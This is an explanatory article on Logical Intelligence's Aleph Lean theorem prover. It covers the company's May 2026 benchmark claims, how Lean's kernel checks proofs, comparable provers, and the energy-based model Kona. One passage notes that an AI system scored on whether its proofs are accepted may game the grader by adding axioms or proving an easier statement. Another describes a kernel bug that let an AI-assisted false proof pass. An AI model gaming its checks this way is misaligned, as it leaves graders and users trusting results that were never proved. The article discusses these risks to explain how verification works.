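# Logical Intelligence's Aleph agent and its May 2026 results on four formal reasoning benchmarks

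## What was announced, and what a machine-checked proof is

In May 2026 Logical Intelligence, an AI company in San Francisco, announced that its agent Aleph had the top score on four benchmarks of formal reasoning. Aleph writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The benchmarks are fixed sets of problems for such systems, some from mathematics and some about how software behaves. The company also promotes energy-based reasoning models and has built one called Kona, but Kona is separate from Aleph, and the May scores are Aleph's.

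The company published its news three times in eight days. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art Across the Leading Formal Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026) appeared on 14 May and Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Tops Leading Formal Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026) on 20 May. A press release from Logical Intelligence (2026) followed on 21 May. The headline results were these:

| Benchmark | Subject | Aleph's result |
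|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | Problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates | 668 of 672 (99.4%) |
| VeriSoftBench | Proofs about real-world software, 100 tasks | 94% |
| Verina | Proofs about software | 100% |
| LeanEval | Hard theorems to prove in Lean | First place |

All of these figures come from the company, and some have more outside support than others. In a footnote of 20 May, the company attributed every score except Verina's to official leaderboards. Verina has no public leaderboard, but the company reported that the benchmark's authors had independently confirmed the result. For LeanEval, the company's first post gives 31 of 60 problems solved, the second gives 27 of 55, and the press release gives no number. The PutnamBench score was also older than the posts implied. On 20 May the company wrote that Aleph had reached the top of several benchmarks that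 week, but the January version of Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) already lists the score of 668, with first place as of 6 January.

In the first post, Logical Intelligence called the benchmarks a stress test for correctness. It rejected the common readings that a high score means artificial general intelligence is near and that tests built on mathematics mean nothing. It also conceded that skill at proving theorems does not carry over to every other domain. It said Aleph is meant for verified code generation, in which an AI system writes a program together with a proof that the program meets its requirements. The press release is inconsistent about how close that is. Verified code generation "nears reality" in the headline but is already "a practical reality for software that powers critical infrastructure" in the opening paragraph. The headline fits the evidence better, because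 only VeriSoftBench and Verina concern software, and further down Logical Intelligence described a limited set of pilots, with a beta version of Aleph to follow later in the year.

### The company and its two products

Eve Bodnia founded Logical Intelligence and is its chief executive. The company's biography, *Eve Bodnia*, describes her as a mathematician and physicist with a doctorate in quantum information and algebraic topology from the University of California, Santa Barbara. The chief of mathematics is Michael Freedman, who won the Fields Medal for work in topology, and the chief of AI is Vlad Isenbaev, a former world champion in the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams. In January 2026 the company named Yann LeCun, previously chief AI scientist at Meta, as founding chair of its Technical Research Board. LeCun has long argued that reasoning should be treated as an optimization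 problem, and he uses energy-based models to do this.

Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An energy-based reasoning model gives each whole candidate solution a number, called its energy, and searches for a candidate with low energy. Pebblebed's *Logical Intelligence*, an investor's introduction to the company, compares the search to a hiker walking downhill to find the valley floor. Kona is the company's model of this type. In its January release, the company promised pilots of Kona 1.0 with partners in energy, advanced manufacturing and semiconductors. A public demonstration accompanied the release, with Kona competing against language models at solving sudoku puzzles. In May, Kona was in alpha release, and the company wrote that verified code generation would eventually need architectures of this kind.

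Logical Intelligence's post about the PutnamBench result describes Aleph as an orchestration layer, meaning software that plans the work, calls AI models and other tools, and combines their results. For the 668 PutnamBench problems, Aleph called GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI. The company said it designed Aleph to work with various reasoning models so that it could test the orchestration without waiting for its own model to mature.

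Aleph's first announcement, in December 2025, helps to explain why people confuse the two. Logical Intelligence reported a score of 76% on PutnamBench under a headline about a shift beyond large language models (LLMs) to "language-free" ones. In the text, however, the company called Aleph "an internal tool built on top of an LLM", and Bodnia said it had not built Aleph to be its core model. Jiang (2025), in *Aleph Prover by Logical Intelligence*, asked about the result on the Lean community's chat server. One user answered that the company used energy-based models, and others supposed that Aleph was some kind of diffusion model, which refines its whole output step by step. The next day, someone posted the company's sentence about the LLM.

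Five months later the internal tool had become the company's main product. Logical Intelligence says it wants customers in energy, manufacturing, industrial automation, finance and hardware design, where a software error can do physical or financial damage. In May it named only one user of Aleph, the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain. According to the company's product page, *Aleph prover*, Aleph has made 27 contributions and added more than 12,000 lines of proof to ArkLib, a cryptographic library associated with the foundation. This is consistent with Pebblebed's account of the company's early commercial traction in cryptocurrency. Other, unnamed customers were using Aleph on their private Lean libraries. The product page also carries two endorsements from mathematicians, one of them Freedman, the company's chief of mathematics.

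Logical Intelligence's statements don't make clear how widely available Aleph was. The standard paragraph at the end of the January and May press releases describes the agent as "available today". But the product page offers a waiting list, and the August version of the company's *Aleph prover* (2026) states that Aleph was not yet publicly available.

### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof includes the small steps that a proof in a mathematics journal leaves to the reader. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines it as a proof checked exhaustively at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that a computer generally does the checking. People used to write formal proofs by hand, and the one for the Kepler conjecture, about how tightly equal spheres can pack together, took around 20 years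 of human work. AI systems now do much of this work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean that its system had produced in 11 days.

Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, and according to Hales it is the most popular one among mathematicians. Leonardo de Moura began it in 2013 while at Microsoft. A nonprofit, Lean FRO, now leads its development and gives September 2023 as the official release date of the current version, Lean 4. Lean is also an ordinary programming language, so the same file can hold a program and a proof about it.

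A small theorem shows the parts. It is the familiar fact that the sum of two even numbers is even.

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem even_sum (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n) := by
  sorry
```

Everything in the theorem up to the sign `:=` is the formal statement. It introduces two natural numbers, `m` and `n`, and two assumptions with the names `hm` and `hn`, that `m` is even and that `n` is even. The conclusion, that `m + n` is even, comes after the last colon. The proof should follow the word `by`, but here there is only `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean lets the file through with a warning, which is convenient for someone who wants to fix the statement first and prove it later. The placeholder itself proves nothing. In overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted*, an introduction to Lean for programmers, it closes even the claim that 2 = 3. A prover such as Aleph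 has to produce something that can stand in its place:

```lean
theorem even_sum (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

In Lean's mathematics library, a number is even if it equals some number added to itself. The first line of the proof therefore uses the assumption about `m` to get a number `a` with m = a + a. The second does the same for `n` and gets a number `b` with n = b + b. The last line uses a + b as the number that, added to itself, gives m + n. `omega`, a tactic for sums of whole numbers, then proves the remaining equation, m + n = (a + b) + (a + b). A tactic is a small program that carries out routine reasoning.

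Tactics can be long and complicated, and anyone may write new ones, so Lean checks their output. Each tactic must produce a proof that spells out every inference in Lean's underlying logic, and a separate program, the kernel, then checks that proof. According to Lean's official reference manual, the kernel is minimal and does nothing except check proofs, so a bug in a tactic does not endanger the soundness of the whole system. When an AI system such as Aleph or GPT-5.2 produces a proof, the kernel likewise checks only the finished proof, however the system found it.

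Suppose a language model writes the proof above but offers a + b + 1 in the last line, along with a confident explanation of why this is the natural choice. Lean ignores the explanation, and `omega` now has to show that m + n equals (a + b + 1) + (a + b + 1), which is too large by two. The tactic fails, and Lean reports an error at that line and does not accept the theorem. A tired reader may also accept "it clearly follows that" in a prose proof, but Lean requires the writer to supply the missing steps or call a tactic that can find them. Logical Intelligence relies on this strict checking when it contrasts Aleph with systems whose output merely looks right.

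Most proofs use results that have already been proved. Mathlib, the library imported in the first line of the example, is a shared collection of mathematics defined and proved in Lean. It began in 2017 and now holds, by Hales's count, nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. Any of those theorems can serve as a step in a new proof. One of them states that the sum of two even numbers is even, so the three lines of proof above could be replaced with a single reference to it, `exact hm.add hn`. When the library has nothing suitable, the person or program writing the proof first states and proves a lemma, a smaller result that helps prove the larger one. A tutorial from Learn X in Y Minutes proves in this way that every natural number is even or odd. It uses the facts that zero is even, that the number after an even number is odd, and that the number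 after an odd number is even. Hard theorems need many more such steps, and choosing them is much of the difficulty for a prover.

The kernel is software and can have bugs. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, describes one found in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known conjecture about whole numbers. The file contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it because the argument exploited a missing check. An older version of nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted the file because of a second, unrelated bug. The Lean developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report. Only code that bypassed Lean's normal front end could trigger the kernel bug, so a proof written normally, like the one above, would not have done so. In October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships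 with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four additional kernels for rechecking proofs, one of which has a formal proof of its own consistency. A kernel error is therefore possible, but it is a much less likely explanation for a wrong result than a human or AI mistake earlier in the process.

Deliberate or accidental cheating is a more practical worry. Lean lets users declare axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. An example on overreacted declares 2 = 3 as an axiom, and Lean then accepts it as true. Lean's manual distinguishes honest attempts, where the only danger is a mistake, from attempts that may try to mislead, and recommends further checks for the second group. An AI system scored on whether its proofs are accepted belongs in that group, whatever its makers intend. Graders have to check for added axioms and confirm that the system proved the theorem it was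 given.

None of these checks shows that the formal statement is the intended one. If someone had typed `m * n` for `m + n` in the example, the result would still be a true theorem, and Lean would accept a correct proof of it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake makes the statement impossible to prove, but if a mistake instead makes a theorem easier than the intended one, Lean will accept a proof of the easier theorem.

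An expert can usually check whether a short formal statement matches the intended theorem, but longer statements are harder to check. The Xena blog reports that the statement of one recent AI-proved theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on some 5,600 lines of definitions, which no one the blog's author had met claimed to have checked carefully. Competition problems are far shorter, but people make mistakes in translating them too. Logical Intelligence reported that Aleph found counterexamples to 15 of the original PutnamBench statements and then proved corrected versions.

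## How Aleph searches for a proof

Aleph searches for a proof by using language models to plan, prove and refine. A model first breaks the theorem into smaller subproblems, which become lemmas in Lean. A model then writes candidate proofs of the lemmas, and the Lean kernel checks them. When some of the attempts fail, a model changes the plan according to which lemmas now have proofs. Logical Intelligence described this loop in its January 2026 post about the PutnamBench result and has added little detail since.

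### The loop

The user gives Aleph a theorem, a time budget and a cost budget. The theorem can be in ordinary language, in Lean, or in a linked GitHub repository. Ordinary language is the riskiest option because Aleph has to translate the theorem into Lean and may get it wrong. A repository suits software better, since a theorem about a program usually depends on definitions elsewhere in the project.

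Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover CLI* is a public program for sending requests to Aleph from a command line. The user names a file and a theorem in it, and can add a written hint, such as a suggestion to try induction. The program uploads the whole Lean project to the company's servers, waits for Aleph to finish working there, and inserts the resulting proof into the user's copy.

Logical Intelligence calls the loop recursive, meaning that Aleph can treat a lemma as a new theorem. If a lemma is too hard to prove directly, Aleph splits it into smaller lemmas, which it can split again. It therefore has to track which goals are still open, which have proofs, and which depend on which. The 672 PutnamBench proofs that Logical Intelligence reported in August 2026 contained 1 to 100 theorems and lemmas each, with an average of about 18. The proofs with only one suggest that Aleph can also prove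 an easy goal without splitting it.

Aleph also runs many Lean checks in parallel. A proof can use an unproved lemma as long as the lemma's statement is fixed, so Aleph can work on different lemmas at the same time. It can also test several candidate proofs of the same lemma at once. An average PutnamBench proof took more than 2,000 checks, so running them one after another would have been slow.

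The search ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or Aleph reaches one of its budgets. If Aleph reaches a budget first, the theorem may still be true. The command-line program lets the user continue a partial or cancelled request with a new budget and hint, which suggests that Aleph saves the lemmas it has already proved.

In pseudocode, the loop looks roughly like this:

```text
prove(goal, budget):
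    plan = split goal into lemmas
    while budget remains:
        for each unproved lemma in plan, in parallel:
            write a Lean proof and have Lean check it
            if Lean rejects it, use the error messages to try again
            if attempts keep failing, call prove(lemma, part of budget)
        if every lemma is proved:
            combine the proofs and have Lean check the whole
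            if Lean accepts it, return the finished proof
        plan = revise plan, given which lemmas are proved
    return the lemmas proved so far
```

The three tasks, the recursion, the parallel checks and the budgets come from the company's description. The rest is a reconstruction based on the simplest way to connect those parts and on how similar systems work. Logical Intelligence has not explained when Aleph stops trying to prove a lemma, how it divides the budget among lemmas, or whether it tries the whole theorem before splitting it.

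### A worked example

The following example is an illustration worked out by hand, not a log of an Aleph run. Suppose the goal is to prove that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ is at least abc(a + b + c) for all real numbers a, b and c. A model might plan to get from one side to the other through two intermediate expressions, which takes three lemmas:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem target (a b c : ℝ) :
    a*b*c*(a + b + c) ≤ a^4 + b^4 + c^4 := by
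  have step1 : a^3*b + b^3*c + c^3*a ≤ a^4 + b^4 + c^4 := by
    sorry
  have step2 : a^2*b^2 + b^2*c^2 + c^2*a^2 ≤ a^3*b + b^3*c + c^3*a := by
    sorry
  have step3 : a*b*c*(a + b + c) ≤ a^2*b^2 + b^2*c^2 + c^2*a^2 := by
    sorry
  exact step3.trans (step2.trans step1)
```

Each `have` states a lemma, with `sorry` in place of its proof. The last line chains the three inequalities. Lean accepts this file, which confirms that the theorem follows if all three lemmas are true. This kind of file is called a proof sketch.

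The prover now works on the three lemmas in parallel. `step3` is easy because the sum of the squares of any three real numbers is at least the sum of their pairwise products, and applying this to ab, bc and ca gives the lemma.

`step1` is harder. Suppose the first few attempts to prove it fail. The prover then splits it further, using the smaller lemma that 3x⁴ + y⁴ is at least 4x³y for all real x and y. The lemma holds because the difference between the two sides equals (x − y)²(2x² + (x + y)²), which is never negative. Applying it to the pairs (a, b), (b, c) and (c, a) and adding the results gives `step1` with both sides multiplied by four, which proves `step1`.

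Every attempt to prove `step2` fails because the inequality is false. With a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0, the left side is 4 and the right side is 2. The mistake is easy to make because a similar inequality does hold for non-negative numbers, with the left side doubled and ab³, bc³ and ca³ added to the right.

The plan has to change, although two of its three lemmas have proofs. `step3` is still useful, since it shows that abc(a + b + c) is at most a²b² + b²c² + c²a². A revised plan keeps it and goes directly from there to a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ with a new lemma, `step4`. The fact about squares and products proves this lemma too, this time with a², b² and c² as the three numbers. The finished proof is shorter than the first plan:

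```lean
theorem target (a b c : ℝ) :
    a*b*c*(a + b + c) ≤ a^4 + b^4 + c^4 := by
  have step3 : a*b*c*(a + b + c) ≤ a^2*b^2 + b^2*c^2 + c^2*a^2 := by
    nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a*b - b*c), sq_nonneg (b*c - c*a),
      sq_nonneg (c*a - a*b)]
  have step4 : a^2*b^2 + b^2*c^2 + c^2*a^2 ≤ a^4 + b^4 + c^4 := by
    nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a^2 - b^2), sq_nonneg (b^2 - c^2),
      sq_nonneg (c^2 - a^2)]
  exact step3.trans step4
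```

`nlinarith` is a tactic for proving inequalities, and the terms in square brackets supply the fact that certain squares are never negative. The new plan leaves out `step1` and the smaller lemma behind it. Both had already been proved, so the money spent on them was wasted.

### Error messages and false lemmas

When Lean rejects a proof, it reports where the problem is and often what remains to be proved at that point. If a model uses a theorem name that doesn't exist, Lean reports the unknown name, and the model can search Mathlib for the right one. If a tactic proves only part of a goal, Lean displays the rest. The model can then repair a few lines and keep the others. Once Lean accepts a lemma, the prover can store it and doesn't have to check it again.

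Language models solve far fewer problems in Lean without this feedback. In *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026), Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, with 128 separate attempts at each. Inside the LEAP prover, which adds error messages, splitting and search, the same model solved all 12. On a separate set of 60 olympiad-style problems, giving the model a correct proof in ordinary language to turn into Lean did not raise the share it solved within 128 attempts. That share stayed at 20% for the easier half and 3.3% for the harder half. The main obstacle was writing valid Lean, which error messages help the model do.

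They help much less with a false lemma. For `step2` in the example, `nlinarith` would report that its search had failed, but it gives the same report for a true inequality when it needs a better hint. The prover can't tell from failed attempts alone whether a lemma is false or just hard. Checking the proof sketch doesn't settle this, because Lean confirms only that the lemmas would imply the theorem. Splitting the lemma further doesn't help either. True statements cannot imply a false one, so if the smaller lemmas together imply `step2`, at least one of them must be false. A prover that never checks whether a lemma might be false can use its whole budget splitting one that cannot be proved.

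A lemma that is true on paper can be false in Lean, because Lean assigns default values to expressions that have no ordinary meaning. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a ByteDance prover, lists many examples. Dividing by zero gives 0, an infinite sum that doesn't converge equals 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers. A mathematician would not bother to state that a denominator is nonzero, but if a model leaves this condition out of a lemma, the Lean version may have no proof.

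A true lemma can also be a bad choice, either because it is as hard as the original theorem or because it belongs to a plan that fails for another reason, as `step1` did. Kung and colleagues found that a sketch can pass Lean's check even when its lemmas are no easier than the goal, and that a prover may keep expanding such plans without getting closer to a proof.

### How similar provers divide the work

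Four other provers combine planning with Lean checks in a similar way, and their makers have published much more about them. Hilbert comes from Apple and the University of California, San Diego, and *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail, including pseudocode. Aristotle comes from Harmonic, a company that builds AI for mathematics, and *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) explains how it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The other two are Seed-Prover 1.5 and LEAP. The four provers differ mainly in how much their makers trained models for Lean and how much they relied on prompting, which means giving written instructions to an existing model.

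| Prover | What its makers trained | What they only prompted | How it splits a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert (September 2025) | Nothing, but it uses a Lean prover that others had trained | A general model that plans, checks subgoals and repairs proofs | Into subgoals when direct attempts fail, up to five levels deep |
| Aristotle (October 2025) | A model that proposes tactics and rates how promising a position is | The steps that turn an informal proof into lemmas | Into a list of lemmas, which it revises after each round |
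| Seed-Prover 1.5 (December 2025) | Models for informal proofs, proof sketches and Lean proofs | A model that grades sketches during training | Into lemmas, up to four levels deep and then up to eight |
| LEAP (June 2026) | Nothing | A general model, for every step | Into a graph of lemmas that different plans can share |
| Aleph | Unclear | Standard language models, for planning, proving and refining | Into lemmas, recursively |

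Hilbert starts with the method that needs the least computation, giving the specialized Lean prover four attempts at the theorem. If they all fail, the general model (Gemini 2.5 Pro in the best version) looks up relevant theorems in Mathlib, writes an informal proof and turns it into a sketch with placeholders. Hilbert then makes each subgoal a separate theorem and gives the specialized prover four attempts at it. If these fail too, the general model judges whether the subgoal is true and correctly stated. If it isn't, Hilbert goes back to the sketch. Otherwise, the general model tries to write a short proof. Hilbert stops this step if a failed proof runs past 30 lines, which it treats as a sign that the subgoal needs splitting again. In the worked example, the general model could have caught the bad subgoal `step2` after four failed proofs.

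Aristotle searches in much smaller steps. Its trained model proposes the next tactic or few tactics from the current state of a Lean proof and estimates how likely the resulting position is to lead to a proof. When a tactic produces several goals that all need proofs, Aristotle starts with the one it rates as hardest, so it wastes no effort on the others if that goal is impossible. It can also try to prove the negation of any single goal, which would show that the goal is false. A prover working in this order might have rejected `step2` before starting on `step1`.

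Aristotle runs this search inside a loop that closely matches the one Logical Intelligence describes for Aleph. A model writes an informal proof, breaks it into lemmas, states them in Lean, and corrects them using Lean's error messages. After a failed round, Aristotle marks each lemma as proved or unproved and asks the model for a new list that keeps the proved ones. According to the Harmonic Team, a round usually fails because the strategy is wrong, the steps are too large, or both, and the prompt asks the model to consider both possibilities. For very hard problems, Aristotle also retrains its search model on its own attempts at the problem before trying again.

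ByteDance's researchers also trained the planning. During training, their sketch model received a reward of 1 if its sketch had at least three lemmas, passed Lean's check and got a quality score of at least 0.7 from a language model. It received −1 if the sketch failed any of these tests or contained even one false lemma. The Lean prover received 1 for a proof that Lean accepted and −1 for anything else. When Seed-Prover 1.5 works on a problem, the Lean prover tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If it disproves a lemma, the sketch model revises the sketch. If it can do neither, the lemma gets an informal proof and a sketch of its own. If the search reaches four levels without success, it starts again with all the lemmas it has proved.

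LEAP works without any of this training. It first tries to prove a goal directly, and if that fails, it plans a set of lemmas. A separate call to the language model checks whether the lemmas are relevant, easier than the goal and likely to lead to a proof. Lean also checks the sketch. LEAP records goals and plans as two kinds of nodes in a graph. A goal needs only one successful plan, and a plan succeeds when all its lemmas are proved. Several plans can share a lemma, so LEAP would prove `step3` only once and could use it in both plans from the example. *Goedel-Architect*, by Chung, Cai and colleagues, also builds a dependency graph of lemmas and refines it as it goes.

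From Logical Intelligence's January description, Aleph looks most like LEAP, since both rely on general language models. But in run reports from November 2025 to August 2026, the company wrote that Aleph was "fine-tuned specifically for proving properties of code", and fine-tuning normally means training a model further. In May 2026, it also mentioned using models like ChatGPT for "various research and training tasks". The company has not named a model that it trained for Aleph. It may have used such a model alongside the standard ones, or "fine-tuned" may refer loosely to adjusting prompts and tools.

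It is also unclear how Aleph handles false lemmas. Aleph can disprove statements, as its counterexamples to faulty PutnamBench problems show, but Logical Intelligence has not said whether Aleph tries to disprove its own lemmas before using more of the budget on them.

### What the company has not published

Logical Intelligence has not released the prover's code, its prompts or a technical paper about Aleph. It has released the command-line program, run statistics and some finished proofs, which anyone can check in Lean. But a finished proof reveals little about the search, because it contains only the lemmas that worked, not the failed plans.

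Logical Intelligence has twice pointed readers to more technical material. In a December 2025 press release, it invited them to visit its website for an "Aleph white paper". The address led to the page of run statistics, which lists times, costs and numbers of lemmas but doesn't describe the method. On 14 May 2026, the company promised more technical information in a separate post by Alex Fetisov, its chief technology officer. He does not appear to have published it by early December.

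Two weeks after the promise, Logical Intelligence published the closest thing to what it had promised, *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026), which describes how Aleph wrote a 33,087-line Lean proof of a result by OpenAI. According to the post, people reviewed a small part of the proof between two runs of Aleph, and one mathematician found errors in two of the statements it relied on. Aleph also found a public Lean repository on its own and suggested using theorems from it, so its search for useful results extends beyond Mathlib. The company used a new version of Aleph after the previous one failed at the task, but it didn't explain what had changed, so the loop it described in January may be out of date.

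Later pages are no more specific. Logical Intelligence's current product page, *Aleph*, describes Aleph as a system that coordinates models, reasoning architectures and verification tools for many kinds of problems. *Documentation* explains how to send a request and notes that only selected accounts can do so through the API. This restriction makes it hard for outside researchers to run experiments on Aleph.

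The most important gap is the lack of an ablation, a test in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system and measure the effect. Varambally and colleagues ran one on Hilbert. On miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems, the specialized prover solved 75% in four attempts, and splitting goals up to two levels deep raised this to 98.4%. Search in Mathlib added about one percentage point and cut calls to the general model from 862 to 548 per problem with the stronger of two provers. The choice of general model mattered far more on PutnamBench. With the same orchestration, Hilbert solved 462 of 660 problems using Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 88 using gpt-oss-120b, a weaker model from OpenAI. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 359 of the 660 problems with its Lean prover alone and 580 with the full system, although the full system also used more computation.

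Nothing comparable exists for Aleph. Its PutnamBench score rose from 500 to 637 in December 2025, but Logical Intelligence had raised the budget and switched to more expensive models for the second run. The benchmark had also gained 12 problems, and the company had started counting problems whose statements Aleph had corrected. These figures therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from planning and refining.

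At Meta, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) later tested h1, a system with a much simpler loop than Aleph's. One language model edits a Lean file, gets the errors after every edit and eventually submits the file as a finished proof. If the checker rejects it, the model writes a summary of its findings and continues. There is no separate planner directing the model to split the goal. With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems, which the researchers count as every solvable one, at a lower cost than Aleph. With GPT-5.2, the model behind Aleph's score of 668, h1 solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition.

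Moalla and colleagues list Aleph among the systems with a workflow designed by people, and argue that the gains from such workflows are often hard to separate from those of stronger models or more computation. They compared h1 more directly with Goedel-Architect, using the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, for both. h1 solved 598 PutnamBench problems and Goedel-Architect solved 597, and h1 cost less per problem.

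They made no such comparison with Aleph, and GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5.2, so their result doesn't show that Aleph's planning is useless. A model in h1 can also split a goal into lemmas. But the result shows that a prover can reach almost the same score without a planner, so Aleph's score is weak evidence for its particular design. Logical Intelligence could find out whether Aleph's planning and refining steps help by running the same model at the same budget with and without them.

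## Whether Aleph is an energy-based model

Aleph is not an energy-based model. It is software that calls models, and the only one Logical Intelligence has said it used for a published Aleph score is GPT-5.2, a language model. Kona, the company's energy-based model, could do some of that work in future, and the company may already have connected it to Aleph without announcing it. Much of the confusion arises because the company often presents Aleph's scores as support for energy-based models in general.

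### How an energy-based model works

The energy is a function E(x, y) of a problem x and a candidate answer y. It is low when y fits x and high when it doesn't. To solve a problem, the model keeps x fixed and searches for the y with the lowest energy.

A small puzzle illustrates the search. The grid below must contain 1, 2 and 3 exactly once in every row and column. The four given digits are x, the five missing ones are y, and E(x, y) is the number of pairs of equal digits that share a row or column.

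```text
Puzzle       First guess    One change    Two changes
_ _ 3        1 1 3          1 2 3         1 2 3
_ 3 _        2 3 2          2 3 2         2 3 1
3 _ 2        3 1 2          3 1 2         3 1 2
             E = 4          E = 2         E = 0
```

The first guess has four clashes: two 1s in the top row, two 2s in the middle row, two 1s in the middle column and two 2s in the right column. Changing the middle digit of the top row to 2 removes two of them, and changing the last digit of the middle row to 1 removes the other two. The grid then has energy 0 and satisfies every rule.

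A language model that fills in the same grid in reading order has to choose the top left digit first. The row and column of that cell allow either 1 or 2. Suppose the model writes 2. The next two digits then both have to be 1, which leaves no legal digit for the end of the middle row, because the row is missing a 2 and the column is missing a 1. The first digit was wrong, but the clash appears only at the fourth, and the model can't change what it has written. Current reasoning models write a draft before the answer, so they can find the clash there and start again, though this takes more tokens.

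Searching for low energy can go wrong too. If the program starts from the rows 2 1 3, 1 3 2 and 3 1 2, the energy is 2, and no change to a single digit lowers it. The solution is four changes away. To escape a local minimum like this, a program has to accept changes that don't immediately lower the energy, or start again from another guess.

A language model can also be described mathematically as an energy-based model. It gives every complete answer a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Setting E(x, y) = −log p(y | x) defines an energy that is lower for more likely answers. Suppose a language model gives the top left digit a 60% chance of being 2 and a 40% chance of being 1, which is correct. After a 1, it completes the grid correctly with probability 0.95, so the correct answer has probability 0.38 and energy 0.97. After a 2, its most likely completion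 has probability 0.3, so that answer has probability 0.18 and energy 1.71. The correct grid has the lower energy, but a model that always writes the most likely next token starts with 2 and never reaches it. In practice, an energy-based model differs in that it searches over whole answers, using a score its makers trained for that purpose.

The puzzle's energy function is a simple count that a person can write down, whereas in an energy-based reasoning model, a neural network learns the function from data. The search also usually works on real numbers, which can change gradually, instead of digits. A cell might hold 0.7 for the digit 1, 0.2 for 2 and 0.1 for 3. If another cell in the same row holds 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the expected number of clashes between them is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.49. Shifting some of the first cell's weight from 1 to 3 lowers this number, because the second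 cell has the most weight on 1 and the least on 3. The gradient of the energy shows which way to change every number in the grid at once to lower the energy.

Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, built a model that works this way. Its current attempt at a problem x is a list of numbers z, and each step updates the list by the rule

z_new = Π(z − α∇E(z; x)).

Here ∇E is the gradient, α sets the size of the step, and Π moves the result back into the set of allowed states. The model stops when the gradient is close to zero. If it has made several attempts, it keeps the one with the lowest energy. With only 1.8 million parameters, it solved 99.9% of the puzzles in a test set called Sudoku-Extreme. It used 345 times less computation than the next-best model in a comparison with others that improve an answer by running it through the same layers repeatedly. Chen and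 colleagues also report strong results on placing chess queens so that none attacks another and on coloring graphs. These puzzles have short, exact rules, and solving them is very different from writing proofs in Lean.

*Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (Whittington, 2026) describes a learned version of an energy function that Hopfield and Tank introduced in the 1980s. After 42 milliseconds of training on one graphics processor, the model solved 99.996% of Sudoku-Extreme. Whittington concluded that energy functions are a very promising way to learn reasoning from data, but that sudoku and mazes are too easy to show whether a reasoning method will scale. The second conclusion matters for Kona, because its main public demonstration is sudoku.

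### What is public about Kona

Late in 2025, Logical Intelligence was developing an energy-based model under the name LI-1.0 and listed it separately from Aleph. The name Kona 1.0 appeared in January 2026, apparently for the same project. The company has described Kona's design in blog posts but has not given its size, training data or energy equation.

According to Logical Intelligence's *Automatic Formal Verification for Code Generation*, its energy-based reasoning models have three learned parts. An encoder turns the problem into numbers in a latent space, the model's internal representation. An energy function gives good outputs low energy in that space, and a decoder turns a point in the space into an output. The output can be a reasoning trace, a written series of steps such as definitions, subgoals and calculations. The company wrote in *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for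 the Interface* (2026) that Kona generates a complete trace at once and can then revise any part of it, and that the energy function can score a partial trace and locate the step that caused a contradiction.

Logical Intelligence's claims about reliability are not very consistent. On its product page, *Kona 1.0*, the company uses the slogan "Certainty, Not Probability" and writes that Kona "replaces trust with proof". But in its post on verified code, it called the learned energy function a "cheap and learnable but imperfect verifier". The second description is more accurate, because a neural network can assign low energy to a wrong answer, just as a language model can assign high probability to one. If Kona wrote a Lean proof, the kernel would still have to check it.

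A September 2026 interview with Patrick Hillmann, the company's chief strategy officer, raises a similar problem. TWiT's *Why Energy-Based AI Models Could Change How Businesses Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the interview, attributes "deterministic and repeatable results" to models like Kona. Repeatability is useful to an engineer who has to certify a system, but it doesn't make the results correct, because a model with a flawed energy function can return the same wrong answer every time.

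#### The sudoku demonstration

Logical Intelligence published its most detailed results for Kona in February, in *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026). Kona and several language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, tried to solve hard sudoku puzzles on a public website. After about a week, Kona had solved 96.2% of its puzzles, in an average of 313 milliseconds. The language models together had solved 2%, and the best of them, GPT-5.2, had solved 6.9%. According to the company, the nearly 13,000 puzzles that Kona solved cost about $4 in computing time, while fees for the language models came to about $11,000.

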